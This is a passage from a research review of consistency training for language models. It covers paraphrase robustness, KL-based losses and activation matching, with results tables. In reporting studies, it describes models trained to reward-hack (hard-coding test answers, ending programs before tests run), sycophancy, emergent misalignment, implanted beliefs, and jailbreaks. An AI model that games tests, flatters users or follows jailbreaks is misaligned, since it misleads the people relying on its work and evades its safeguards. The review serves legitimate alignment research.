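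This fits Lee and colleagues' pretraining result, in which new kinds of text about a document helped more than paraphrases. But a paraphrase of the cake description only repeats its contents, while a document about bakery safety also describes what hotter ovens would mean for the staff. A later question about bakery safety is then partly about something the model has already read. The benefit may come from spelling out the claim's consequences rather than from varied wording, and the experiment does not separate the two. Slocum and colleagues also report only answers here, so the comparison can't show whether diverse documents affect hidden states differently from paraphrases.

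Another experiment held the number of training steps fixed and repeated a smaller set of documents. This worked about as well as using 40,000 different documents for the more plausible claims, but worse for claims that contradict basic knowledge. On a false claim about software comments, the share of answers consistent with the claim fell from 80% to 50% when the set contained only 2,000 documents. A model seems to need more varied evidence when it has more existing knowledge to overcome.

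That is mildly encouraging for making true facts robust, because such training would reinforce what the model already knows. But at $80 and 20 million tokens per claim, training on a million facts would cost $80 million and require 20 trillion tokens. The method would be practical at that scale only if far fewer documents were enough or if training on some facts also made others more robust.

### Beliefs that pass the tests

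A model can pass most of these tests without learning a claim in the way its developers intended. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an implanted belief may be a form of role-play or appear only in some contexts, and that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is as hard as checking whether it holds any other.

Training a model to cheat on coding tests, for instance by ending the program before the tests run, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Describing the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt prevents this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present such cheating as acceptable. The model then expressed this view when asked directly, in related tasks, and when challenged.

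The documents did not protect against misalignment from training that rewarded cheating. After that training, models previously trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been. Documents did influence later learning when they linked cheating to specific ethical views not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method is better at adding associations than at overriding existing ones.

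Their documents concern a value judgement rather than a fact, and they did not use truth probes, so the result does not contradict the hidden-state evidence. But it makes the behavioural tests less reassuring, because a model can answer consistently across many tasks and challenges while an older association still shapes what it learns next.

### Generating hard paraphrases

Fine-tuning on questions is a more direct way to make answers consistent. A simple version would use a language model to paraphrase each training question and leave the answer unchanged. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary paraphrases are often poor training material because they either nearly copy the original or change its meaning. On TruthfulQA questions, Qwen3-4B preserved the meaning of 98% but mostly produced near copies, while Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording more but preserved the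 meaning of only 65%.

They therefore trained Qwen2.5-3B to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause another model to answer it wrongly. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of paraphrases for each question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest of the group. In the first stage,

reward = C + D

C is 1 if a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, classifies the paraphrase as having the same meaning as the original. Otherwise, the whole reward is 0. D ranks the paraphrase from 0 to 1 by how much it differs from the others in its group, in both words and sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning).

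The second stage used about 7,000 questions that an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly. This copy now answered the paraphrase instead, and the judge compared its answer with the correct one:

reward = C + D + H if H > 0, and 0 otherwise

H is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a wrong answer. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning, differs most from its group and leads to a wrong answer receives a reward of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while an equally unusual one that leaves the answer correct receives no reward. The first stage is necessary because an untrained generator changes the meaning so often that it would rarely receive any reward in the second stage.

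The finished generator preserved the meaning of 87% of TruthfulQA questions, according to the judge. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, a single paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B fail on 40% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. With five paraphrases of each question, it failed on at least one paraphrase for 87% of them. The corresponding rates for GPT-5, a much stronger model, were 10% and 26%.

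Some of these failures may come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning. In a sample of 100 TruthfulQA questions, human annotators accepted 83% of the paraphrases, slightly fewer than the judge accepted across the full set. Training that rewards wrong answers also favours changes in meaning that the judge misses, and taking the worst of five paraphrases makes these mistakes more likely to affect the result.

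The main advantage of Yu and colleagues' generator seems to be its small size. They showed that a 3B model can learn to write hard paraphrases, but DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, could already write them from the same instructions without special training. On TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B had originally answered correctly, single paraphrases from the trained generator caused failures on 46%, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V3. Counting the worst of five paraphrases for each question, the rates were 86% for the generator and 85% for DeepSeek-V3.

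### Training on the hard paraphrases

Yu and colleagues then used their generator to create training data for Qwen3-8B. They paraphrased questions from the training portion of SimpleQuestions, discarded paraphrases that failed the meaning check, and paired the rest with the original correct answers. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA to predict the answer from the paraphrased question. The training loss treats each paraphrase separately, unlike an explicit consistency loss, which would compare the answers to two wordings.

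To test the result, they had four generators paraphrase each test question eight times. One had written the training data, and the other three were ordinary language models. They tested on SimpleQuestions and PopQA, another set of short factual questions, which they had not used in training. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B correctly answered every valid wording of a question, and how often it correctly answered at least one, before and after fine-tuning.

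| Paraphrases from | SimpleQuestions, every wording | SimpleQuestions, at least one | PopQA, every wording | PopQA, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% | 7.9% → 11.1% | 26.2% → 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% | 9.2% → 12.9% | 24.5% → 23.0% |

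Fine-tuning made the model much more consistent. With paraphrases from Hallucination-R1, the share of SimpleQuestions items that it answered correctly in every wording, out of those it got right at least once, rose from 16% to 48%. On PopQA, this share rose from 16% to 35%. The gains were similar with the other generators, so the model had not simply learned to handle one generator's style.

The fall in the "at least one" columns suggests that the model did not gain much knowledge. A model that guesses differently on each paraphrase has eight chances to be right by luck, so greater consistency can lower this score without any loss of knowledge. Average accuracy on individual paraphrases rose by 3 to 5 percentage points on SimpleQuestions and by 1 to 3 points on PopQA, so the main change was that correct answers became concentrated on fewer questions.

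The results show that answers to new questions became steadier after fine-tuning on paraphrased questions, but not that the hard paraphrases were responsible, because Yu and colleagues did not fine-tune other copies of Qwen3-8B on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases for comparison. Any fine-tuning on SimpleQuestions might teach the model what sort of answer is usually correct in that dataset. If most of its questions about a film's language have the answer "English", a model that always answers "English" will be consistent and often right. The smaller gain on PopQA fits this explanation, but it would also fit a real skill that transfers imperfectly. Yu and colleagues also scored PopQA by exact match, so learning to write short answers in the expected form could have helped there.

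They also provide little evidence about the truth representation. Before fine-tuning, Yu and colleagues examined a few cases in which a paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B change a correct answer to a wrong one. They converted the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities and compared those of the right and wrong answers. With the original question, the later layers gave increasingly more weight to the right answer, but with the paraphrase they shifted towards the wrong one. The paraphrase therefore affected the model's internal processing as well as its final answer.

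Repeating this analysis on Qwen3-8B before and after fine-tuning would show whether the later layers had become steadier too, but Yu and colleagues measured only answers at that stage. The repeated analysis would still not measure separability. That would require retraining a truth probe on new paraphrases before and after fine-tuning.

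## Training the model to give the same answer to every wording

Consistency training directly compares the model's answers to two wordings of the same question, which Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning never did. This comparison doesn't require correct answers, because a program can check whether two outputs agree without checking whether either is true. Training data is therefore easy to produce, but a model can learn to give the same false answer to both wordings.

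### The consistency objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is an input, such as a question, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of altering it, such as two wordings. The function f extracts the quantity that should match, which could be the answer, the answer's probability or a hidden state. The function d measures the disagreement, and E averages over inputs and alterations. The choices of alterations, f and d all affect what the model learns. For example, a model trained to agree across paraphrases may still be sensitive to typos, and a loss that compares only answers allows the hidden states to differ.

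A common choice for d is the symmetric KL divergence. If p and q are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers under two wordings, then

L = ½ [ KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) ], where KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the question is a yes-no one, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other.

KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

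KL(q‖p) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311

L ≈ ½ (0.226 + 0.311) ≈ 0.269

The loss is positive even though the answer is "yes" both times, so training also evens out the model's confidence. The loss is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, whether both are 0.9 or both are 0.01. If training could adjust the log-odds of the two answers independently in small steps, the probabilities would meet at about 0.8. The more confident answer would move less, so it would have more influence on the final probability. Neither the loss nor the final probability depends on whether "yes" is correct.

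### From ParaRel to Flip-Flop Consistency

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) used an early version of this loss in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They studied BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. Their benchmark, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, the model should complete both "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" with "Showtime". BERT-large gave the same answer to two patterns for the same relation only 61.1% of the time, even when it had to choose from a list of possible answers for that relation. A baseline that always gives the relation's most common answer is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate.

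They then continued training the smaller BERT-base with two losses: the two-sided KL divergence between every pair of patterns (without the factor of ½) and BERT's ordinary fill-in-the-blank loss. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others.

| Further training | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct under every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Fill-in-the-blank loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
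| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Nearly half of the 5.8-point gain in consistency came from the ordinary loss. The consistency loss added the other 3.1 points on relations absent from its training data, so its effect transferred, though not by much. The trained model did no better than the original on paraphrased reading-comprehension questions. A model trained without the ordinary loss became much more consistent but less accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

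Later methods tried to work without correct answers at all. One of them, swarm distillation, trains the output distribution for each wording to match the others, which pulls them all towards their average, bad wordings included. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, choose the target more carefully. For each training question, their algorithm does the following:

1. It collects the model's answer under every available prompt template, of which each dataset has 4 to 15. If no answer gets more than half of the votes, it skips the question.
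2. It trains the model to give the majority answer under every template, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
3. It ranks the templates that produced the majority answer by margin, meaning how much likelier the model finds that answer than the best alternative. The few with the largest margins become the target group.
4. It uses KL divergence to pull the output distribution for every other template towards the target group's average, and pulls harder when those templates give the majority answer a much lower probability. It also pulls the members of the target group towards one another.

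If every template already gives the same answer by a wide margin, the algorithm treats them all as the target group. In a made-up example, three of five templates produce "yes" and two produce "no". With a target group of two, training pulls the least confident "yes" and both "no" answers towards the two most confident "yes" answers, whether or not "yes" is correct.

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 11 classification datasets. The table gives averages over those datasets. F1 is a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, and the last column is the standard deviation of F1 across templates.

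| Training | Agreement between two templates | Mean F1 | Spread of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Majority answer only (step 2) | 78.5% | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Full algorithm | 78.5% | 56.5 | 6.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on the majority answer. Also matching the output distributions across wordings adds 0.6 points of F1 but does not increase agreement, and swarm distillation, which only matches distributions, has little effect. Training on a good target answer therefore seems to matter much more than directly training the model to agree across wordings.

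The gains partly carried over to other tasks. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement rose in 64. On four datasets, training on some templates also helped on templates the model had not seen, and more training templates generally helped more. The tests used only ordinary prompt templates, so the results don't cover typos or translation.

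The method worked less well where the majority answer was unreliable, as on WiC, a task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The original Qwen model's F1 on WiC was only 11.5, and training lowered it to 10.0 while raising agreement from 85.0% to 87.0%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training lowered F1 from 35.4 to 29.8 while raising agreement from 59.5% to 65.1%.

### Collapse to a single answer

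A model trained only with a consistency loss can minimize it by ignoring the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, observed this with MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. On 158 yes-no questions about chest X-rays, paraphrasing the question changed the model's answer 14.6% of the time. They first trained the model with only the symmetric KL loss above. Within one pass over the training data, it was answering "Yes" to every question regardless of the image, and its accuracy had dropped to chance.

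The KL loss cannot penalise this, since a constant answer is the same under every wording. They therefore added a term for the correct answer y:

L = ½ [ KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) ] − λ [ ln p(y) + ln q(y) ]

They set λ to 1. If "yes" is correct and the model gives it the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the accuracy term is 0.105 + 0.511 and the total loss is about 0.885. A collapsed model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 every time has a consistency loss of zero, but its total loss is about 9.2 whenever the answer is "no". If half of the answers are "no", its average loss is about 4.6, so collapsing no longer gives the model a lower loss.

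With the combined loss and 500 training pairs, the share of answers that changed fell from 14.6% (23 questions) to 4.4% (7 questions). Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On a Spanish set of X-rays that the model had not trained on, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

These results show that an accuracy term prevents collapse, but they don't show that the consistency term helps once the accuracy term is included, because Sadanandan and Behzadan did not report training with the accuracy term alone. The accuracy term already trains the model to answer correctly under both wordings, and a model that does so is also consistent.

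### Consistency losses compared with plain paraphrase training

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison in a robotics experiment. The experiment used OpenVLA, a language model that its developers fine-tuned to turn a camera image and an instruction into robot arm movements. In the simulated benchmark, the model had learned each of ten tasks with a single fixed instruction. It succeeded 85.6% of the time with those instructions and 47.6% of the time with paraphrases.

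Each run continued training on the same demonstrations. Some runs replaced the original instruction with one of 210 paraphrases, either always or half of the time. Another added a symmetric KL loss, which penalized differences between the model's outputs for the original and the paraphrased instruction.

| Further training | Original instruction | Paraphrases | New paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
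| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Original instructions only | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Half paraphrases | 82.4% | 78.4% | not tested |
| Half paraphrases, with KL loss | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Training on paraphrases removed the drop in success caused by rewording, and adding the KL loss gave no measurable further improvement. Compared with training on paraphrases alone, adding the KL loss changed success on paraphrases by −2.0 percentage points (95% interval −7.2 to +3.2), so a small benefit is still possible.

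At the start, the KL divergence between the outputs for the two instructions was very large, at 6.62 per action token. But when training pairs both instructions with the same demonstrated movement, both output distributions move towards that movement, and so towards each other. This leaves very little divergence for the explicit KL loss to remove.

This was an extreme case because the model had seen only one instruction per task. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used for testing changed the task, though excluding them made little difference to the measured penalties.

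The evidence from language tasks is more mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared ways of training on many prompt templates, using Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion. One method, PPCL, combines the ordinary loss on each wording with a penalty on the divergence between the output distributions for different wordings. PPCL was the best method on every measure for the larger Llama model, but on both Qwen3 models it was worse on every measure than training on a single template. Sadrieh attributes the failures to poor transfer, because PPCL made answers more consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones. Simply shuffling many templates through the training data was more reliable.

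Sadrieh also examined why sensitivity to wording is hard to remove. On average, about 54% of the sensitivity came from the combination of template and example, so a template that fails on one question may work well on the next. Different wordings of an example also pull the model's weights in different directions. In the smaller Llama model, at least two templates pulled in opposite directions on 57% of the weights.

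Sadrieh's own method, Prompt-TIES, computes a separate update for each wording and, for each weight, keeps only the updates that point in the majority direction. This roughly halved the variation across wordings of the same example in the two small models, but the advantage disappeared in the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

Sadrieh picked the six commonsense test questions that the model answered most inconsistently after ordinary multi-template training. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, though one of those four answers was wrong.

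### Keeping an answer in misleading context

Another way to prevent collapse is to hold one side of the comparison fixed. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called Structure-Aware Training. They had first noticed that misleading context can change even consistent answers. Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but adding such context to the prompt cut its accuracy on them to 33.8%.

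For the training experiment, they chose 100 facts that Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct did not know. They fine-tuned it on paraphrased questions and answers about these facts, then made two copies of the result. One copy, the teacher, stayed frozen. The other, the student, received each question with extra text in front of it, which was either related to the fact or general background. Training minimised

KL( P_teacher(y | x) ‖ P_student(y | c, x) )

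where x is the question, c the added context and y the answer. The student can't reduce this loss by giving one answer to everything, because the teacher's answers differ from question to question.

Xu and colleagues then tested the models under two kinds of pressure. In one, other speakers in the prompt backed a wrong answer or discussed it at length. In the other, the misleading text came from a source such as a friend, a blog or an academic paper. They compared the method with fine-tuning on paraphrased questions alone and with fine-tuning on questions that drew on supporting evidence.

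| Training | No pressure | Other speakers | Sources | Average under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% | 30.9% |
| Questions with supporting evidence | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 60.6% |

This is a large improvement, but it was measured by adding misleading context while keeping the question the same. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model would still get the new facts right if the question contained a typo or was written in a different style.

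It also doesn't isolate the effect of the KL loss. The student started as the model in the first row and was trained further with unrelated and related text in front of the questions. A fair control would train that model further on the same contexts, with the correct answer as an ordinary label. In the robot experiment, a similar control accounted for nearly all the benefit.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

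The symmetric KL loss stays the same if "yes" and "no" trade places. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for "yes" under two wordings give the same loss as 0.1 and 0.4, so the loss doesn't favour the true answer over the false one. In an example from ParaRel, BERT-large named Microsoft as the creator of Yahoo! Messenger under all three patterns that Elazar and colleagues examined. A loss that compares only the chosen answers would be zero there, and one that compares probabilities would at most make the model's confidence in Microsoft more uniform across the patterns.

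The same ambiguity arises whenever training makes two things agree without fixing either one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its stated rules and its behaviour match. If a stated rule is to refuse a certain request but the model complies, training can remove the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule.

Africa and Mani tested how often this kind of training makes a fault worse. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, which produced 108 faulty models:

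- Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting loopholes, for example by hard-coding the answers to a test.
- Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice.
- Reliance on a spurious cue, such as a link between the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review and a middling score.
- Sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

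They then applied seven consistency methods. Five use the model itself to produce new training answers, for example by keeping the most probable of three attempts, or by keeping an answer only if it agrees with the answer in another format. The sixth, bias-augmented consistency training, records the model's answer to a plain prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when a misleading cue is added. The seventh is similar but uses hidden states instead of answers. The table shows how often each fault became rarer across all seven methods, and the average change with bias-augmented training.

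| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer | Change with bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points |
| Spurious cue | 50% | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points |

The average increase in sycophancy with bias-augmented training came from only 20 runs and could be due to chance, but the 25% across all methods could not. (The paper gives a total of 602 runs, although the runs behind the second column add up to 682.)

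Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary and strengthens stable ones. Their sycophantic models followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When an 8B and a 70B model produced training answers for the same prompts, the two models' answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

A simpler control, which trained the model on its own most likely answers without comparison or selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy about the same (−0.7). The five methods that generate answers may therefore reduce reward hacking mainly because they retrain the model on its own output. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when training used the most probable of three attempts, and by 7.8 when the model revised its own drafts, so selection or revision probably contributes to that increase.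 The difference from the control was statistically clear for only one method.

The starting model also mattered a great deal. With Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base models and hardly changed (−0.2) in the instruction-tuned ones. The faults were artificial, and none was a mistaken belief about the world. The result is still worrying, because confirming that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 is close to a factual error, and a factual error that a model makes in every wording is a very stable fault.

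### Filtering, labels and room for correction

One response is to train only on targets that are likely to be right. Flip-Flop Consistency does this by requiring a majority of wordings to produce the same answer. If a model answers yes-no questions correctly 70% of the time under each of five wordings, and its errors are independent, the majority answer is correct 84% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the majority answer is correct 32% of the time. If it makes the same errors under every wording, the majority answer is no more accurate than the answer to a single wording.

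Li and colleagues give a version of this argument for averages. If wording k causes a systematic error b_k and random noise ε_k, and the noise is independent across K wordings, the average output has an expected squared error of

| (1/K) Σ b_k |² + (1/K²) Σ E|ε_k|²

Using more wordings shrinks the noise term, but the first term shrinks only if the systematic errors cancel. In the robot experiment, they mostly didn't cancel. Choosing the most central of the movements produced by three paraphrases gave 53.2% success, compared with 47.6% for one paraphrase and 85.6% for the original instruction.

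Filtering by confidence has a similar limit. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring of several attempts makes a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. In most of their tests, the score had little relation to the fault. A confidence filter therefore helps only to the extent that confident answers are more likely to be true, and this relationship is weakest for popular misconceptions.

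Correct labels are a better safeguard because they distinguish true answers from false ones. The medical study shows that they also prevent collapse. But they correct only the answers to labelled questions, and if every training question has a label, ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrases may work just as well. A consistency loss would be most useful when labels are scarce, with some questions trained on labels and the rest on agreement alone. Training on three ParaRel relations improved consistency on 25 others, which modestly supports this approach. However, it could also make stable errors on the unlabelled questions more stable.

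It would therefore make sense to correct known errors before training for consistency, and to check for new ones afterwards. Africa and Mani recommend roughly this for sycophancy. They also found that their faulty models, which at first almost never gave useful answers to harmful requests, became more compliant with them in 489 of 494 runs.

A model should be able to change its answer, even when that answer is correct. All the misleading contexts in Xu and colleagues' tests pushed towards a wrong answer, so a model that ignored context altogether would have lost no accuracy under pressure. Their frozen teacher was also wrong about 8% of the time, and the training taught the student to keep those answers too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could protect false beliefs from correction. One could test this by giving the model good evidence against one of its errors and seeing whether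 it changes its answer.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check by giving the robot model an instruction for a different task, to see whether it had become robust by ignoring instructions. It completed the original task only 2.8% of the time after training on paraphrases, compared with 2.4% before, so it was still using the instruction. The equivalent for factual questions would be to mix in changes that should alter the answer, such as adding "not" or replacing "Paris" with "Chicago". A model that gives the same answer to paraphrases and a different answer after these changes has learned which differences in wording matter.

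### Steady answers and hidden states

The losses in this section mostly compare outputs, and there is little evidence about their effect on hidden states. Hejabi and colleagues compared the final-layer hidden state just before the answer across templates. Training raised the average cosine similarity on 10 of 11 datasets, by 0.040 overall. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average distance between the two classes rose from 0.028 to 0.032, while the average distance within a class fell from 0.022 to 0.018. Training therefore had not simply made all the hidden states more alike.

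That is encouraging, but this hidden state directly determines the answer, so we would expect it to become more similar as the answers did. Hejabi and colleagues also averaged over templates before measuring the distances between classes, which hides how well any single wording separates them. They could have measured separability by training a truth probe on new wordings, but they did not.

Earlier hidden states can remain as sensitive to wording after this training as they were before. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states grouped mainly by sentence pattern rather than by subject. They also found that, in most of the models they tested, the strength of this grouping had almost no relation to how consistent the answers were. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that hidden states can change while answers stay the same.

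Sadanandan and Behzadan's medical study gives more direct evidence. They found a feature at layer 17 that changed sharply between "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?", two wordings that led the model to opposite answers. Removing the difference in that feature undid 28% of the shift in the model's preference for "yes" over "no", compared with 8% for randomly chosen features.

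The researchers then tried training different parts of the network. Training layers 0 to 10 made the model's confidence steadiest, but training only layers 25 to 33 also stopped its answers from changing with the wording on 355 validation questions. Training only those later layers left the hidden states before layer 25 the same as in the original model, so the feature at layer 17 still varied with the wording.

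## Training hidden states to match across wordings

Consistency training can also compare hidden states directly, so that a model can't satisfy the loss by adjusting only its last layers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-studied method, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They designed it for misleading cues rather than paraphrases, so most of the evidence concerns sycophancy. ACT is the one hidden-state method among the seven that Africa and Mani tested on faulty models.

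### How Activation Consistency Training works

Each training example is a pair of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and lists the possible answers. The wrapped prompt asks the same question but adds a cue, such as a remark that a maths expert usually picks the wrong option. The loss is

L = average over l and t of | h(l, t, wrapped; θ) − h(l, t, clean; θ₀) |²

where h is the hidden state at layer l and token t, θ is the set of weights in training, and θ₀ is the set of weights before training. Only the first term can change. The second is a frozen reference.

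This reference prevents collapse, where all hidden states become identical, as the frozen teacher does in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Africa and Mani instead recompute the clean hidden states at every step and block gradients through them, so their reference can drift as the weights change.

The frozen reference doesn't directly protect the trained model's behaviour on clean prompts. The loss is computed from the trained model's hidden states on wrapped prompts only, so its hidden states on clean prompts could change as a side effect.

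Training also requires choosing which tokens to compare. When the cue comes first, the question that follows has the same tokens in both prompts, but the cue's own tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues found that training became unstable when they matched every position, so they match only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. These tokens come after the cue, so their hidden states can carry its influence, which the loss removes. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), this run is in practice the end of the chat template, the fixed text that closes a user's message.

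### Effects on sycophancy

Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching hidden states would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a clean prompt and copied its hidden states into the run on the wrapped prompt, at every layer and every prompt token. On MMLU questions with a suggested wrong answer, the model avoided that answer 86% of the time, up from 49% without copying. Copying at layer 20 alone raised the rate to 65%.

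The 86% is about as high as this model could go. It gets 39% of the unmodified questions wrong, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one 13% of the time without being sycophantic. But copying in every hidden state practically replaces the wrapped prompt with the clean one, so the 86% is a rough ceiling for ACT, not an estimate of what training achieves.

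After ACT, the same model avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time. The table compares ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave the clean prompt. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU accuracy: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
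| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

The two methods were about equally effective on the Gemma models. If the rough ceiling is right, ACT closed 40% to 55% of the gap on each. Only BCT made a clear difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions. Irpan and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU. ACT lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on the smallest and largest models, and accuracy was higher after BCT than after ACT on three of the five models.

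ACT did much worse than BCT on jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Using both losses worked about as well as using BCT alone, perhaps because the ACT loss had a very small weight.

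### Hidden-state distance and output loss

While training Gemma 3 4B on the sycophancy data, Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses in each run. BCT made the model's answers to clean and wrapped prompts more alike but moved its hidden states for those prompts further apart. ACT brought the hidden states together but barely reduced the output loss.

Output training can make the answers to two prompts agree while moving the prompts' hidden states further apart. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and only the first affects the answer. The clean prompt gives (1, 0), and the wrapped prompt gives (−0.5, 1), which produces the wrong answer. The squared distance between them is 3.25. If output training moves the wrapped state to (1, 3), the answers match, but the squared distance rises to 9.

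The small change in output loss under ACT is not very surprising, because the output loss scores every token of the model's original response and ACT trains on no response tokens. A model can switch to the right option without becoming much more likely to reproduce the original response word for word.

Output training can therefore move the hidden states for different wordings further apart, although this does not necessarily harm the truth representation.

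### Matching MLP states and attention patterns

Each layer has two parts that add to the hidden state. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced a matching loss for each part.

MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) compares the intermediate values inside the MLP. If m and m₀ are these values for the wrapped prompt and the frozen clean reference, the loss for one token at one layer is

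L = 1 − (m · m₀) / (|m| |m₀|)

This is zero when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Gautam and colleagues freeze the MLP weights and train only small additions to the attention weights. Training can therefore change what information reaches the MLP, but not how the MLP processes it.

Attention Consistency Training (AttCT) compares where each token looks. An attention head gives each token a set of weights over itself and the earlier tokens, and these add up to 1 like probabilities. If a and a₀ are the wrapped and clean weights and m is now their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

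L = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(a₀‖m)

Unlike the plain KL divergence, this stays finite even when one prompt gives zero weight to a token that the other prompt uses.

Gautam and colleagues trained five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 sycophancy prompts. They measured how much more often a model chose an answer when the prompt suggested it. The table shows how much of this effect remained after training. It also shows the results of a separate test in which a score of 50% would mean no sycophancy.

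| Method | What it matches | Effect remaining, held-out prompts | Effect remaining, MMLU | Separate sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | answers | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| ACT | hidden states | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLPCT | MLP states | 19% | 10% | 84% |
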